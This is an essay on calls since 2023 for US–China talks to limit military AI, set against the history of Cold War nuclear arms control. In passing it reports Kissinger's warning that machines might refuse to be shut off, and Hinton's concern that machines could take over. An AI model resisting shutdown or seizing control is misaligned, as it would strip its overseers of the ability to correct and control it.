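# Calls since 2023 for US–China arms control talks on artificial intelligence

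## Arms control and its timing in the nuclear age

Since 2023 a number of former statesmen, scholars and officials have urged the United States and China to negotiate limits on artificial intelligence (AI). The most prominent call came in October 2023 from Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist. Their call and many of the others draw on a reading of the Cold War. The United States built the atomic bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union followed in 1949, and the two countries accumulated tens of thousands of warheads before they agreed on a ceiling for any of their nuclear forces. Advocates want Washington and Beijing to start talking earlier. Their reasoning, the timing argument, is that rivals should open talks before a dangerous technology matures, because they will find it harder to agree on limits afterwards.

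### Limits, contacts and checks

Arms control means agreed limits between rivals on making, testing, deploying or using weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also includes research in its definition. In the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, for example, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Such agreements are rare. They require some trust between states, which, as CNAS points out, is hardest to find in the intense rivalries where limits would help most.

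A confidence-building measure is a voluntary, usually non-binding step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, for example, did not require either side to give up any warheads. People have not always distinguished such measures from arms control. President Kennedy (1963) welcomed the hotline as a "practical step forward in arms control and disarmament". Usage is stricter now. Writers in War on the Rocks (2026), an online security magazine, classify the AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 as confidence-building because it has no means of enforcement or verification.

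Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Inspectors verify compliance with the Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968. For the missile agreements of 1972, each superpower relied on its own equipment, including satellite cameras. Governments often resist verification because the access that reassures a rival can also expose weak points in their own forces.

### From Stimson's memorandum to the ceilings of 1972

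The idea of early talks predates the bombing of Hiroshima. In September 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt and British Prime Minister Winston Churchill considered telling the world about the atomic bomb project to seek an international agreement on its control. They rejected the idea and asked for the utmost secrecy, according to the note of their conversation that Churchill enclosed in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

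About a year later, and five weeks after Hiroshima, the US secretary of war took the opposite view. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Henry Stimson (1945) proposed that the United States, after consulting Britain, approach Moscow directly and offer to stop making and improving bombs if the Soviets and the British did the same. It would also impound its existing bombs if all three governments promised never to use one without the consent of all. Stimson expected the Soviets to master the bomb in four to twenty years, and he thought the exact number mattered less than their frame of mind when they did. If the Americans went on negotiating while "having this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", he wrote, the Soviets would grow more distrustful and work harder on a bomb. He conceded that an early approach might bring a Soviet bomb a little sooner,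 but judged that the smaller risk. Kissinger and Allison made nearly the same argument about the timing of AI talks 78 years later.

Stimson's deputy, Patterson, agreed. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, he argued that the American monopoly would last twenty years at most and noted that Stimson had not proposed revealing how to build the weapon. But Stimson himself wrote loosely of "sharing the atomic bomb" in his covering letter, and Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, describe his plan as one for sharing the American monopoly.

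Truman and his secretary of state, James Byrnes, instead preferred to leave the matter to the United Nations. According to the US Department of Energy, this spared them from dealing directly with the Soviets for the time being. Stimson had warned against this approach because he doubted that Moscow would seriously consider a proposal from a group of smaller nations.

Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, presented the American plan to the UN on 14 June 1946. An international authority would hold a worldwide monopoly over the dangerous parts of atomic energy. Any violator would face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would hand over its knowledge and its bombs in stages, as controls took hold. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, with a convention outlawing the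 bomb first and measures to enforce it afterwards. Each government was in effect asking the other to go first. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* slightly overstates the deadlock in finding that neither side showed any inclination to move over the next six months. Cables published in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection bodies, though he placed them within the Security Council system, where Moscow had its veto.

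On 30 December 1946 the UN commission adopted a report on Baruch's terms by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Peter Kihss (1946) reported in a dispatch collected in *1946*. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further, and by early 1947 it had no chance of adoption.

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, the earliest date in Stimson's range. By then the United States had 200 nuclear weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), and by 1953 both countries had hydrogen bombs, roughly a thousand times more powerful. Talks on a nuclear test ban opened in May 1955, as alarm about radioactive fallout grew, and lasted more than eight years. The US National Archives, in *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, attributes the delay to the technical problems of verification, deep differences over security and changing East–West relations. The United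 States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on 5 August 1963. It still allowed underground tests so long as no radioactive debris crossed a border.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Nonproliferation Treaty on 1 July 1968. Its main burden fell on states without nuclear weapons, which promised not to acquire them. The superpowers found this easier to agree on than limits on their own arsenals. That day President Lyndon Johnson announced that the Soviets had also agreed to discuss limits on missiles and missile defences. Seven weeks later, as Russian Life (2007) recounts, the Soviet army invaded Czechoslovakia, delaying the talks until November 1969.

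The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to 200 interceptor missiles, later 100, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* explains that the Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, though each side could add launchers on submarines if it retired older launchers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, calls the outcome the first US–Soviet agreement to limit the two countries' nuclear weapons systems.

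### Hotlines and risk reduction centres

The first confidence-building measure, a hot line between Washington and Moscow, came quickly once a crisis had frightened both governments. The Soviet Union had suggested safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and in 1962 each side included better communications in its draft disarmament treaty, as one item in a large package. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States proposed a separate agreement on the communications link. The two sides signed it on 20 June 1963. The State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes a telegraph circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio backup through Tangier. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Washington used the line to keep Moscow from misreading its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean.

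At the Moscow summit of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. In the late 1960s their ships had bumped one another and their aircraft had made threatening passes. The two countries agreed to keep clear of each other's naval formations, stop simulating attacks, and review the record every year. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the agreement did not affect the size or weaponry of either fleet. In 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, though this was an official's judgement without a count to support it.

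The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987 are the best documented. In 1983 a working group under Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres where the two sides could discuss nuclear doctrine and help manage crises. Under the agreement that Washington and Moscow signed on 15 September 1987, each side only set up an office, staffed around the clock, that sends the other the notifications their treaties require. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, count more than 25,000 such notifications under the New START treaty alone.

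Gottemoeller and Zhukov compare two episodes. On 11 September 2001, with the Pentagon's own link to Russia down, the deputy secretary of state used the US nuclear risk reduction centre to tell Moscow that the American alert was not directed at Russia. In 1995, Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch of a research rocket, but the notice never reached the radar crews, and President Boris Yeltsin put his strategic forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a message through the Russian centre would have prevented the scare. They also concede that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented accidental escalation. Two anecdotes are limited evidence, but a message line is inexpensive enough that it needs little evidence to justify it.

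| Date | Step | Time since Hiroshima | Years since the first Soviet test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 1963 | Hotline | 17 years 10 months | 14 |
| August 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | 18 years | 14 |
| July 1968 | Nonproliferation Treaty | 22 years 11 months | 19 |
| May 1972 | ABM Treaty and Interim Agreement | 26 years 9 months | 23 |
| September 1987 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | 42 years 1 month | 38 |

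### Three claims inside the timing argument

Using this history to argue for early AI talks requires three claims: that nuclear limits came late and at great cost, that earlier talks could have brought earlier limits, and that AI leaves governments less time than nuclear weapons did. The nuclear record bears on each claim differently, so each needs separate treatment.

Eighteen years passed between Hiroshima and the first nuclear test ban, and nearly 27 between Hiroshima and the first ceilings on nuclear arsenals. It may be fairer to count from 1949, when there were two nuclear powers to negotiate, which gives 14 and 23 years. Kissinger and Allison put the combined peak of the American and Soviet arsenals at more than 60,000 weapons and the spending at trillions of dollars. They also cite a 1962 American intelligence estimate that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after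 a successful American first strike.

The figure of 60,000 warheads is about right for the combined American and Soviet stockpiles in the late 1980s. The Carnegie Endowment puts the Soviet peak at over 40,700 in 1986, and Pentagon figures in Hypertextbook's *Number of Nuclear Warheads* put the American stockpile at 22,217 in 1989, so some 63,000 is a reasonable estimate. Adding the two countries' peaks gives a higher total of about 72,000, but they never had that many at once, because the American stockpile had shrunk since its peak of 31,700 in 1966, also a Carnegie figure. Allison's 2024 essay *The National Insecurity of AI* gives more than 50,000 warheads on each side, which is above either country's peak in the Carnegie figures.

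The Soviet stockpile kept growing for fourteen years after the 1972 ceilings, which limited launchers at a time when a single missile could already carry several warheads. This is the strongest case in nuclear history for the claim that delaying talks does harm. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* traces the problem to the postponement of 1968–69. During that year the United States successfully tested missiles with multiple warheads, five years ahead of the Soviet Union, and the talks then placed no restrictions on them. It is uncertain whether talks held on time would have stopped the new warheads, because a government that expects a five-year lead has a strong reason to protect it. Both governments had already agreed to talk when the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia led to the postponement, so the delay did not come from a lack of foresight.

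The dates cannot settle whether talks in the 1940s could have prevented the arms race between the two countries. The United States made an offer in 1946, before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and the Soviet Union refused it. Defenders of the timing argument can reply that the United States never tried Stimson's version, which was direct and began with an American halt. But Stalin had launched his crash programme in August 1945, the month before Stimson wrote.

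Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any offer. Atomic Archive's *The Beginnings of the Cold War*, for example, attributes the refusal to the terms of Baruch's plan, which would have stopped the Soviet programme and left the United States far ahead while the two sides worked out the details. The Wilson Center's commentary on the Soviet cables doubts that Stalin thought agreement possible or even desirable, and quotes Gromyko's conclusion forty years later that Stalin would never have given up a bomb of his own.

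Limits may also have come late for reasons that earlier talks could not have changed. Kissinger and Allison observe that constraints emerged where each side could verify what the other was doing, and in 1946 there were no satellites to count missile silos. As long as one side was far ahead, the other saw a freeze as defeat, and the stronger side saw little reason to give up its advantage. Fear also seems to have helped bring about agreement, as the six months between the first separate hotline offer and the signing suggest. If these were the real obstacles, earlier talks would have produced more speeches like those of 1946. They might still have taught each side how the other thought, though that is a smaller benefit than the timing argument promises.

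The remaining claim, that AI leaves less time, is about AI, so the nuclear dates cannot test it. Kissinger and Allison wrote in 2023 that the technology was moving too fast for lengthy negotiations, and that governments had to agree on restraints before they built AI into their security systems. The nuclear record does show how long negotiations can take. A negotiation that began in October 2023 and took as long as the one on the test ban would end in early 2032. One as long as the missile talks of 1969–72 would have ended in spring 2026. Faster progress in AI therefore strengthens the case for starting early, but also makes a treaty of the Cold War kind less likely to arrive in time.

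CNAS finds that limits are easier to agree on before governments have built a weapon into their forces, because they have less to give up and fewer officials at home to defend it. But it also finds that early limits are harder in other ways, because governments do not yet know what the weapon is worth or what it will look like in use. They may refuse to forgo it, or they may ban the wrong thing. At The Hague in 1899, delegates prohibited projectiles filled with poison gas but did not think to prohibit gas in canisters. Germany exploited that gap early in the First World War.

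## Calls for AI talks with China before October 2023

In 2019, Kissinger doubted that arms control for AI was possible. Four years later, he and Allison argued for it in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, but his earlier reasons for doubt remain a serious objection to that position.

### Kissinger's change of mind

Henry Kissinger became interested in AI in 2016, when Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, persuaded him to attend a lecture on it at the Bilderberg conference, a forum for American and European leaders, according to Time. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 28 February 2019, the columnist Thomas Friedman asked him whether his experience with nuclear weapons made him see a similar need to regulate AI. Kissinger replied that nuclear arms control had been a "theory of numbers", in which countries reduced the number of weapons they held. It depended on transparency,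 which he thought would be very hard to establish in AI, where "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons". The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, reported his reply in *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019).

He explained his reasoning more fully the same year in *The Metamorphosis*, an essay in The Atlantic written with Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, the dean of MIT's new computing college. They argued that arms control had depended on disclosure, but a government that develops weapons and tactics through secret AI simulations gains an advantage from its rivals' ignorance and would lose it by disclosing them in negotiations. Control therefore becomes "elusive, if not impossible". They also asked whether governments facing weapons they could not understand would be more tempted to strike first.

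This goes further than the familiar point that software is hard to inspect. A missile still deters after the other side has counted it, so the superpowers lost fairly little by letting satellites photograph their silos, but a surprising tactic loses much of its value once the rival knows about it. Kissinger said something similar on 5 November 2019 at a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. He said a state cannot openly threaten a rival with an AI capability as it can with a nuclear weapon. But Gizmodo's *Henry Kissinger Warns That AI Will Fundamentally Alter Human Consciousness* reported that he now spoke of having to "rethink" arms control, which is milder than calling it nearly impossible.

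In May 2021 Kissinger told the German newspaper Die Welt that both the United States and China might in theory be able to win a high-tech conflict, but that they should choose not to and should limit the contest "by some kind of understanding". He also insisted that the United States maintain its performance in AI and an adequate defence. In the South China Morning Post's *Kissinger warns China and US to guard against all-out artificial intelligence conflict*, Zhu Feng, a professor of international relations at Nanjing University, called Kissinger's view practical and necessary, but thought Kissinger had less influence in Washington than he once had.

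Kissinger made a fuller proposal on 16 November 2022, at a forum in Washington National Cathedral. According to Ignatius, in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*, Kissinger imagined President Joe Biden telling the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that their decisions on AI-driven warfare could destroy the world and that neither could gain a unilateral advantage. They should therefore agree, as a first principle, not to fight a high-tech war against each other. The two governments would then create small institutions to inform their leaders about the dangers, and these institutions might keep in touch about how to reduce them. Anne Neuberger, Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, shared Kissinger's concern about AI on the same panel.

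The main change was in his view of whether anyone could win. In 2019 he had treated secrecy as a real advantage. In 2021 he thought both sides might be able to win but should refrain, and in 2022 he said a unilateral advantage was impossible. If he was right, a government gains little by hiding what it has, which greatly weakens his earlier objection. He had also come to fear the machines, not just the rival. He told the Cathedral audience that nuclear weapons cannot start themselves based on their own perception of danger or pick their own targets. His views shifted before the excitement over ChatGPT, which OpenAI released two weeks after the forum.

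Kissinger pressed the point in two interviews in May 2023. He warned on CBS that the speed of AI would cause trouble in a crisis, as Bove (2023) reported in *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers*. In earlier arms races, he said, you could develop plausible theories about how you might prevail, but AI was "a totally new problem intellectually". He told The Economist that the United States and China were in a situation like the one before the First World War, when neither side had much room for concessions. Such a rivalry would once have made war inevitable, he said, but nuclear weapons and AI had changed the circumstances. Bove also reported Kissinger's warning that machines might one day refuse to be shut off, which he based on the views of scientists who, he said, knew more than he did.

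A lead in AI might still be valuable. The lack of a theory of how to prevail does not prove that nobody can, and a government unsure whether a lead would be decisive may race harder to be safe. The Cathedral proposal also did not solve the transparency problem. Kissinger could recommend a promise not to fight and a pair of small offices without answering his 2019 argument, because neither requires disclosing capabilities. They are closer to confidence-building measures than to arms control.

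### Which limits could work

In spring 2023, Lamberth and Scharre published *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, an article adapted from the 2022 CNAS report. It sets out two conditions for successful arms control: states must want the limit and be able to carry it out.

Whether states want to limit a weapon depends on its military value weighed against its perceived horror. Most states have renounced chemical weapons, but nuclear disarmament remains out of reach because nuclear weapons are so much more useful, even though they cause far more suffering. Whether states can carry out a limit depends on a clear line between what it allows and forbids, each government's control over its own forces, verification, and how many countries have to agree. A lapse in control helped end the restraint Germany and Britain first showed in the Second World War, when they held back from bombing each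 other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint broke down. A rule for autonomous weapons would be similarly fragile if a malfunction could break it.

AI does badly on nearly all of these conditions. Many militaries expect it to transform warfare, it has no precise definition, and many actors can use it. A weapon that uses AI may also look just like one that doesn't. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that a ban on all military AI is unworkable, but that states might limit particular uses. They consider four ways to check compliance, all of which have weaknesses.

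| What the parties check | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Inspectors examine the code in a weapon | The owner can update the code after they leave |
| Physical features | A ban on all small armed drones, with or without AI | States must also give up weapons that use no AI |
| Visible behaviour | Rules for how autonomous ships act near other vessels | Hidden uses escape, such as AI in nuclear command |
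| Computing power | Restrictions on the advanced chips used for training | Trained models need far fewer chips and can spread |

They focus mostly on computing power because chips are physical objects that governments can track. The amount used to train the leading models grew ten billionfold between 2010 and 2022. A developer needs so many chips at once that restrictions can work even if some chips get past them. However, better software makes the restrictions less effective. The computing power needed for a given level of performance on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021, and open equivalents of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 appeared within 14 months.

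They suggest a modest first agreement in which states adopt rules for encounters between uncrewed, autonomous vessels, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. They also want wider dialogue, including Track II exchanges (unofficial talks among experts and former officials), and think the United States and China could shape other countries' expectations by going first. They do not expect quick results. The leading military powers met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938 to discuss arms control and achieved little that lasted.

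The United States had already begun to write its own rules for military AI. In February 2023 Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, presented 12 non-binding norms in The Hague. They included human control over any launch of nuclear weapons and respect for the Geneva Conventions, according to *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* (Manuel 2023). The norms were unilateral and did not constrain China or Russia, though Lamberth and Scharre thought such statements could influence how other militaries use AI. The nuclear norm is also among the hardest to verify, since a rival cannot see what software does inside a command system. Biden and Xi nevertheless jointly affirmed the same principle in November 2024.

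### Arguments for starting at once

Anja Manuel, a co-founder of the consulting firm Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel, made the timing argument in the Financial Times in March 2023, seven months before Kissinger and Allison did. She pointed to the almost two decades that passed between the American offer of 1946 and the first nuclear treaties. She did not expect China, Russia, the United States or the EU to accept limits on military AI soon.

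Manuel also argued that early talks would help officials and technical experts get to know one another and learn which of their assumptions about the other side were dangerous. Repeated meetings would produce a rough list of uses that everyone considered unacceptable, which would help even without an agreement. The nuclear record supports these benefits better than it supports hopes of an early treaty, because a rival that is behind can gain them without accepting a freeze. Her closing claim, that decades of arms control negotiations are the reason nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, is weaker because fear of retaliation could explain at least as much.

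In *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution*, the American writer Robert Wright (2023) called on the United States to reverse what he saw as a slide toward a second cold war and to draw China into an international effort to guide AI. He wanted a policy change on the scale of the one George Kennan proposed in his 1947 article on containing the Soviet Union, but toward engagement rather than confrontation. He argued that domestic rules would not be enough, including the federal licences for powerful models that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested. Wright thought the social disruption AI was almost certain to cause was dangerous enough to justify this change, even without a risk that AI would destroy humanity.

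Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had recently left Google, thought the United States and China might cooperate on AI because both would lose if the machines took over, just as both would lose a nuclear war. But Hinton, whose remarks Bove also collected, added that companies and countries could develop AI in secret much more easily than nuclear weapons.

*The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, August 2023) argued that the nuclear model was out of date. Ian Bremmer heads the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman was then running the AI company Inflection AI. They wrote that AI systems are far easier to develop, steal and copy than nuclear weapons, and that private companies control them. In their view, governments might restrict the chips needed to build the best models, but could do little to stop a trained model from spreading.

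They proposed three bodies or regimes in its place. A scientific panel like the one on climate change would establish facts. A second regime would manage relations between the major AI powers, with guardrails for Washington and Beijing that a third party would propose and police. A "Geotechnology Stability Board", modelled on the body that watches for global financial crises, would respond to dangerous disruptions. Technology companies would take part in summits and sign agreements, which would give firms like Suleyman's a say in their own regulation.

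For the second regime, they still borrowed from nuclear arms control, suggesting that chips and data centres be monitored as arms control inspectors monitor weapons. They also suggested that the United States and China cooperate to stop open-source models from teaching users to make chemical or biological weapons. So they mostly objected to the idea that a deal between two governments would be enough.

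Bremmer and Suleyman thought that AI governance must have no gaps anywhere, since a single escaped model could do great harm. Lamberth and Scharre thought that an imperfect system could still be worthwhile. Both views can be right because they concern different stages. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips, so a few smuggled ones matter little, but once a dangerous model is public, one copy is enough to do harm. A US–China agreement on chips would therefore be most useful before such models spread, which is a better technical reason for early talks than the nuclear analogy.

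Bremmer and Suleyman were more pessimistic about the politics than Kissinger. Both governments, they wrote, saw AI as a zero-sum contest that would give the winner a decisive edge for decades, and feared a rival's lead more than the technology's dangers. If they were right, Kissinger's opening line to Xi was based on a premise that Biden would have had to prove.

### Chip controls as a way to buy time

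In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the sale of the most advanced chips to China. Biden presented the step partly as a chance for American industry to regain its competitiveness, but officials at the Pentagon and the National Security Council also saw it as a form of arms control, according to The Japan Times. They reasoned that without the chips, the Chinese military might be slower to develop AI weapons, which would give the White House and other governments time to work out rules for AI in sensors, missiles and cyberweapons.

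Kissinger wanted talks with China before the technology matured, while the officials wanted to slow China down until there were rules to discuss. Lamberth and Scharre supported much of the officials' approach, although they also wanted dialogue with Beijing. They recommended holding back China's production of advanced chips while keeping its firms dependent on American technology, so that Washington could go on restricting their access to computing power. This was possible for a time because the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together controlled 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment. But China was importing more than $400 billion worth of chips a year, and Lamberth and Scharre warned that the controls gave manufacturers a reason to design American technology out of their products.

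The plan also depended on China's willingness to negotiate while it was behind. Kissinger had warned in the Die Welt interview that confronting China at every level would produce "a maximum of resistance". China had long refused the kind of nuclear arms control talks the Soviet Union had held, and US officials said it would not discuss limits until it had caught up with the United States and Russia, Ignatius reported. If Beijing took the same view of AI, controls that kept it behind would delay the agreement they were meant to allow time for. China agreed to talk about AI in November 2023, with the controls still in force, but accepting limits would have been a much larger step.

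## The Kissinger–Allison essay of October 2023

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in Foreign Affairs on 13 October 2023. Kissinger, who was 100, died the following month. The two had spent two years discussing AI with a group of technology leaders. They acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether AI would let small groups make viruses that kill on a scale only great powers could once achieve, or whether it might erode nuclear deterrence. They thought governments should act anyway and revise their choices as they learned more. They drew on the nuclear age for guidance but warned that history does not provide ready-made solutions.

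The essay contains little evidence about AI. Kissinger and Allison argue mainly by analogy, so their argument depends a good deal on where they think the analogy holds and where it fails.

### Shared interests and a narrow window

Kissinger and Allison start from the idea that enemies can find "islands of shared interests" in the middle of a race. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the bomb away from other states. Each also worried that rogue actors might seize a weapon on the other's territory, so the two governments told each other how they guarded their arsenals. Later, once neither side could attack without destroying itself, fear led both to hold back. But before that stalemate, they write, Washington and Moscow had already agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance and had banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The order matters because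 nobody has shown that AI creates anything like mutual destruction. If rivals cooperate only when each can destroy the other, the nuclear record offers little guidance to two countries that are still racing.

Kissinger and Allison wrote that in 2023 only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most advanced models. This gave the two countries a "narrow window of opportunity" to write guidelines against the most dangerous advances and uses. They do not spell out what would close the window, but the rest of the essay suggests that other countries could learn to train such models, or that the two powers could build AI so deeply into their military forces that neither would remove it.

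They then give three reasons why governments cannot simply repeat what they did with nuclear weapons. First, private companies lead the development of AI, and in competing with one another they will give too little weight to the national interest. Second, governments could count missiles, but AI is digital. It advances in people's minds and in laboratories, and its use is hard for outsiders to see. Third, AI moves too fast for lengthy negotiations, so they argue that restraint has to come "before AI is built into the security structure of each society".

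Kissinger and Allison equate this deadline with the moment when machines begin to set their own objectives, which some experts expected within five years, or by 2028. These are different events, because an army can build AI into its drones without any machine choosing its own goals. By November 2024, Allison and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, were citing Ukraine as a key example of how AI and autonomous systems were changing war, according to Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024). Part of the deadline had therefore passed within about a year if it depends on military integration, but governments had longer if it depends on machines setting their own goals.

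### A success that took decades

Kissinger and Allison describe arms control, from the test ban to the New START treaty of 2010, as part of a historic American success, along with nearly eight decades without a great-power war and only nine nuclear-armed states. They argue that arms control developed over decades and that AI will not allow that much time.

At an Axios conference in November 2023, Schmidt said that it had taken 18 years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki to reach a treaty on test bans, and that "we don't have that kind of time today", as The Hill's *AI could endanger humanity in 5 years* reported. The stronger claim that the nuclear powers could have agreed on limits earlier would require explaining why the offers of 1946 failed. Kissinger and Allison don't have to explain this, since they need to show only that AI develops faster than diplomats work.

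Yet the history they tell does not help the case for early talks. The one early attempt they describe, from Stimson's proposal to Baruch's plan, failed, and the agreements they admire came after both countries had large arsenals. In 2026 *Before parity*, published in China Books Review, used this history to argue that, with China in the Soviet role, a credible conversation about control would have to wait until Beijing had comparable capabilities.

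That condition may be closer than it sounds. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the lead of the best American model at 2.7 percent in March 2026. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that a gap once estimated at 12 to 14 months had narrowed to two or three months, despite American chip controls. Both figures cover only models, and Kissinger and Allison had already noted that China lagged in making advanced chips. The Stanford figure also predates Anthropic's April 2026 disclosure of Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. Still, parity in models looked months away in early 2026, and an argument for waiting until parity is much weaker if the wait is that short.

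### What the essay proposes and rejects

The proposals run from steps that companies could take at once to an international agency in the longer run.

| Who would act | Step | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI companies | Set up groups to study the human and geopolitical effects of their work | At once |
| US president and Congress | Create a national commission to propose mandatory safeguards | At once |
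| Biden and Xi | Talk privately about AI arms control | Around the Asia-Pacific summit of November 2023 |
| Biden and Xi | Set up an advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists and others | Before their next round of discussions |
| Countries with advanced AI programmes | Negotiate an international framework and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | In the longer run |

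In the private conversation, each president would explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from "exporting risks". Kissinger and Allison modelled the advisory group on unofficial Track II diplomacy, but they wanted the two presidents to create it. The commission would recommend domestic safeguards, such as continuous assessment of the computing capacity needed to train models like GPT-4 and stress tests for extreme risks before a company releases a new model.

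None of the steps Kissinger and Allison propose before formal negotiations would limit what either country could build. They want the presidents to discuss arms control, and the result they hope for is "guidelines". This modesty follows from their account of the problem, since leaders who do not yet know what AI can do will struggle to say which capability to cap. A government could therefore carry out most of the essay's proposals without accepting any arms control.

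Kissinger and Allison reject three proposals. The billionaire Elon Musk wanted developers to pause for six months, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus wanted a global governmental body to control it. They argue that all three repeat nuclear-era ideas that failed because they required leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They add that no great power has ever given up developing a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival, and that even Britain and France built their own nuclear weapons while under American protection.

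This reason applies better to some of the proposals than to others. Abolition and global control would need an authority above states, but a pause would not. The United States and the Soviet Union froze their missile launchers in 1972 by ordinary treaty. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Kissinger and Allison cite as a success, both countries limited missile defences they could have deployed. Great powers have restrained themselves when their rivals did the same and each could verify the other's compliance, so Kissinger and Allison's generalisation applies only to a country that stops alone.

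Stopping alone may also set a country back less than they assume. The economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause at a later stage of AI, when systems can automate much of the research. In its example, the follower is six months behind and at first gets 81 percent of its progress by learning from what the leader has already done. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy as it closes in, so it needs twelve months to catch up instead of six. The leader could therefore pause for six months and still be ahead, though by less. But Gan assumes these numbers as a scenario and does not estimate them, and even with them the leader would lose its lead in a long pause.

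The proposed agency can be reconciled with the rejection of global control if the objection is to international ownership. The American plan of 1946 would have given an international authority sole possession of atomic weapons, whereas the IAEA inspects nuclear material that belongs to states.

### Open-weight models and later entrants

The two-country premise has held up fairly well for training the most advanced models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, which came third. The nuclear analogy also does not require a strict duopoly, since the United States and the Soviet Union had enough influence to bring about the Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 even though Britain, France and China had already tested weapons.

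The premise is weaker for the dangers Kissinger and Allison raise first. Whether a small group can make a virus with AI's help depends on being able to run a capable model rather than train one. Kissinger and Allison do not discuss open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

However, much of the supply comes from the two countries. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to many companies' models, were Chinese, according to Asia Society, which attributes this to their low cost and demand for capable open-source models. Washington and Beijing could therefore still influence which models their companies release next. They can do much less about models already in circulation, so each release reduces their opportunity to limit misuse.

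Both governments have begun to worry about the risks of open AI models. China's internet regulator urged developers of open models in 2025 to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a government-affiliated think tank tested 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks, according to The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026). In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested open models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, for unsafe behaviour. This is plausibly a shared interest, but the American tests also serve the competition between the two countries because they use American models as the benchmark.

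Companies pose a larger problem for the premise than third countries do, because two presidents can agree on limits quickly only if their companies will observe them. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) restate the timing argument with this in mind in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*. They want restraint before armies have adopted a technology or it has taken forms that governments would find hard to restrict, and they think decisions inside AI laboratories can bring about either situation before governments understand the choices. In April 2026 their institute, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, brought more than 100 people from AI companies, governments, US national laboratories, universities and think tanks to Pacific Grove, California, to discuss nuclear and biological dangers. Seven principles followed, including human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.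 Kissinger and Allison would have started with the two presidents and left the companies mostly to national rules.

### Speed and obsolescence

Kissinger and Allison expected governments to revise their choices repeatedly. That is sensible for one government setting its own rules, but rivals may have to negotiate each revision. The rapid development of AI makes talks urgent, but it also makes any agreement go out of date sooner.

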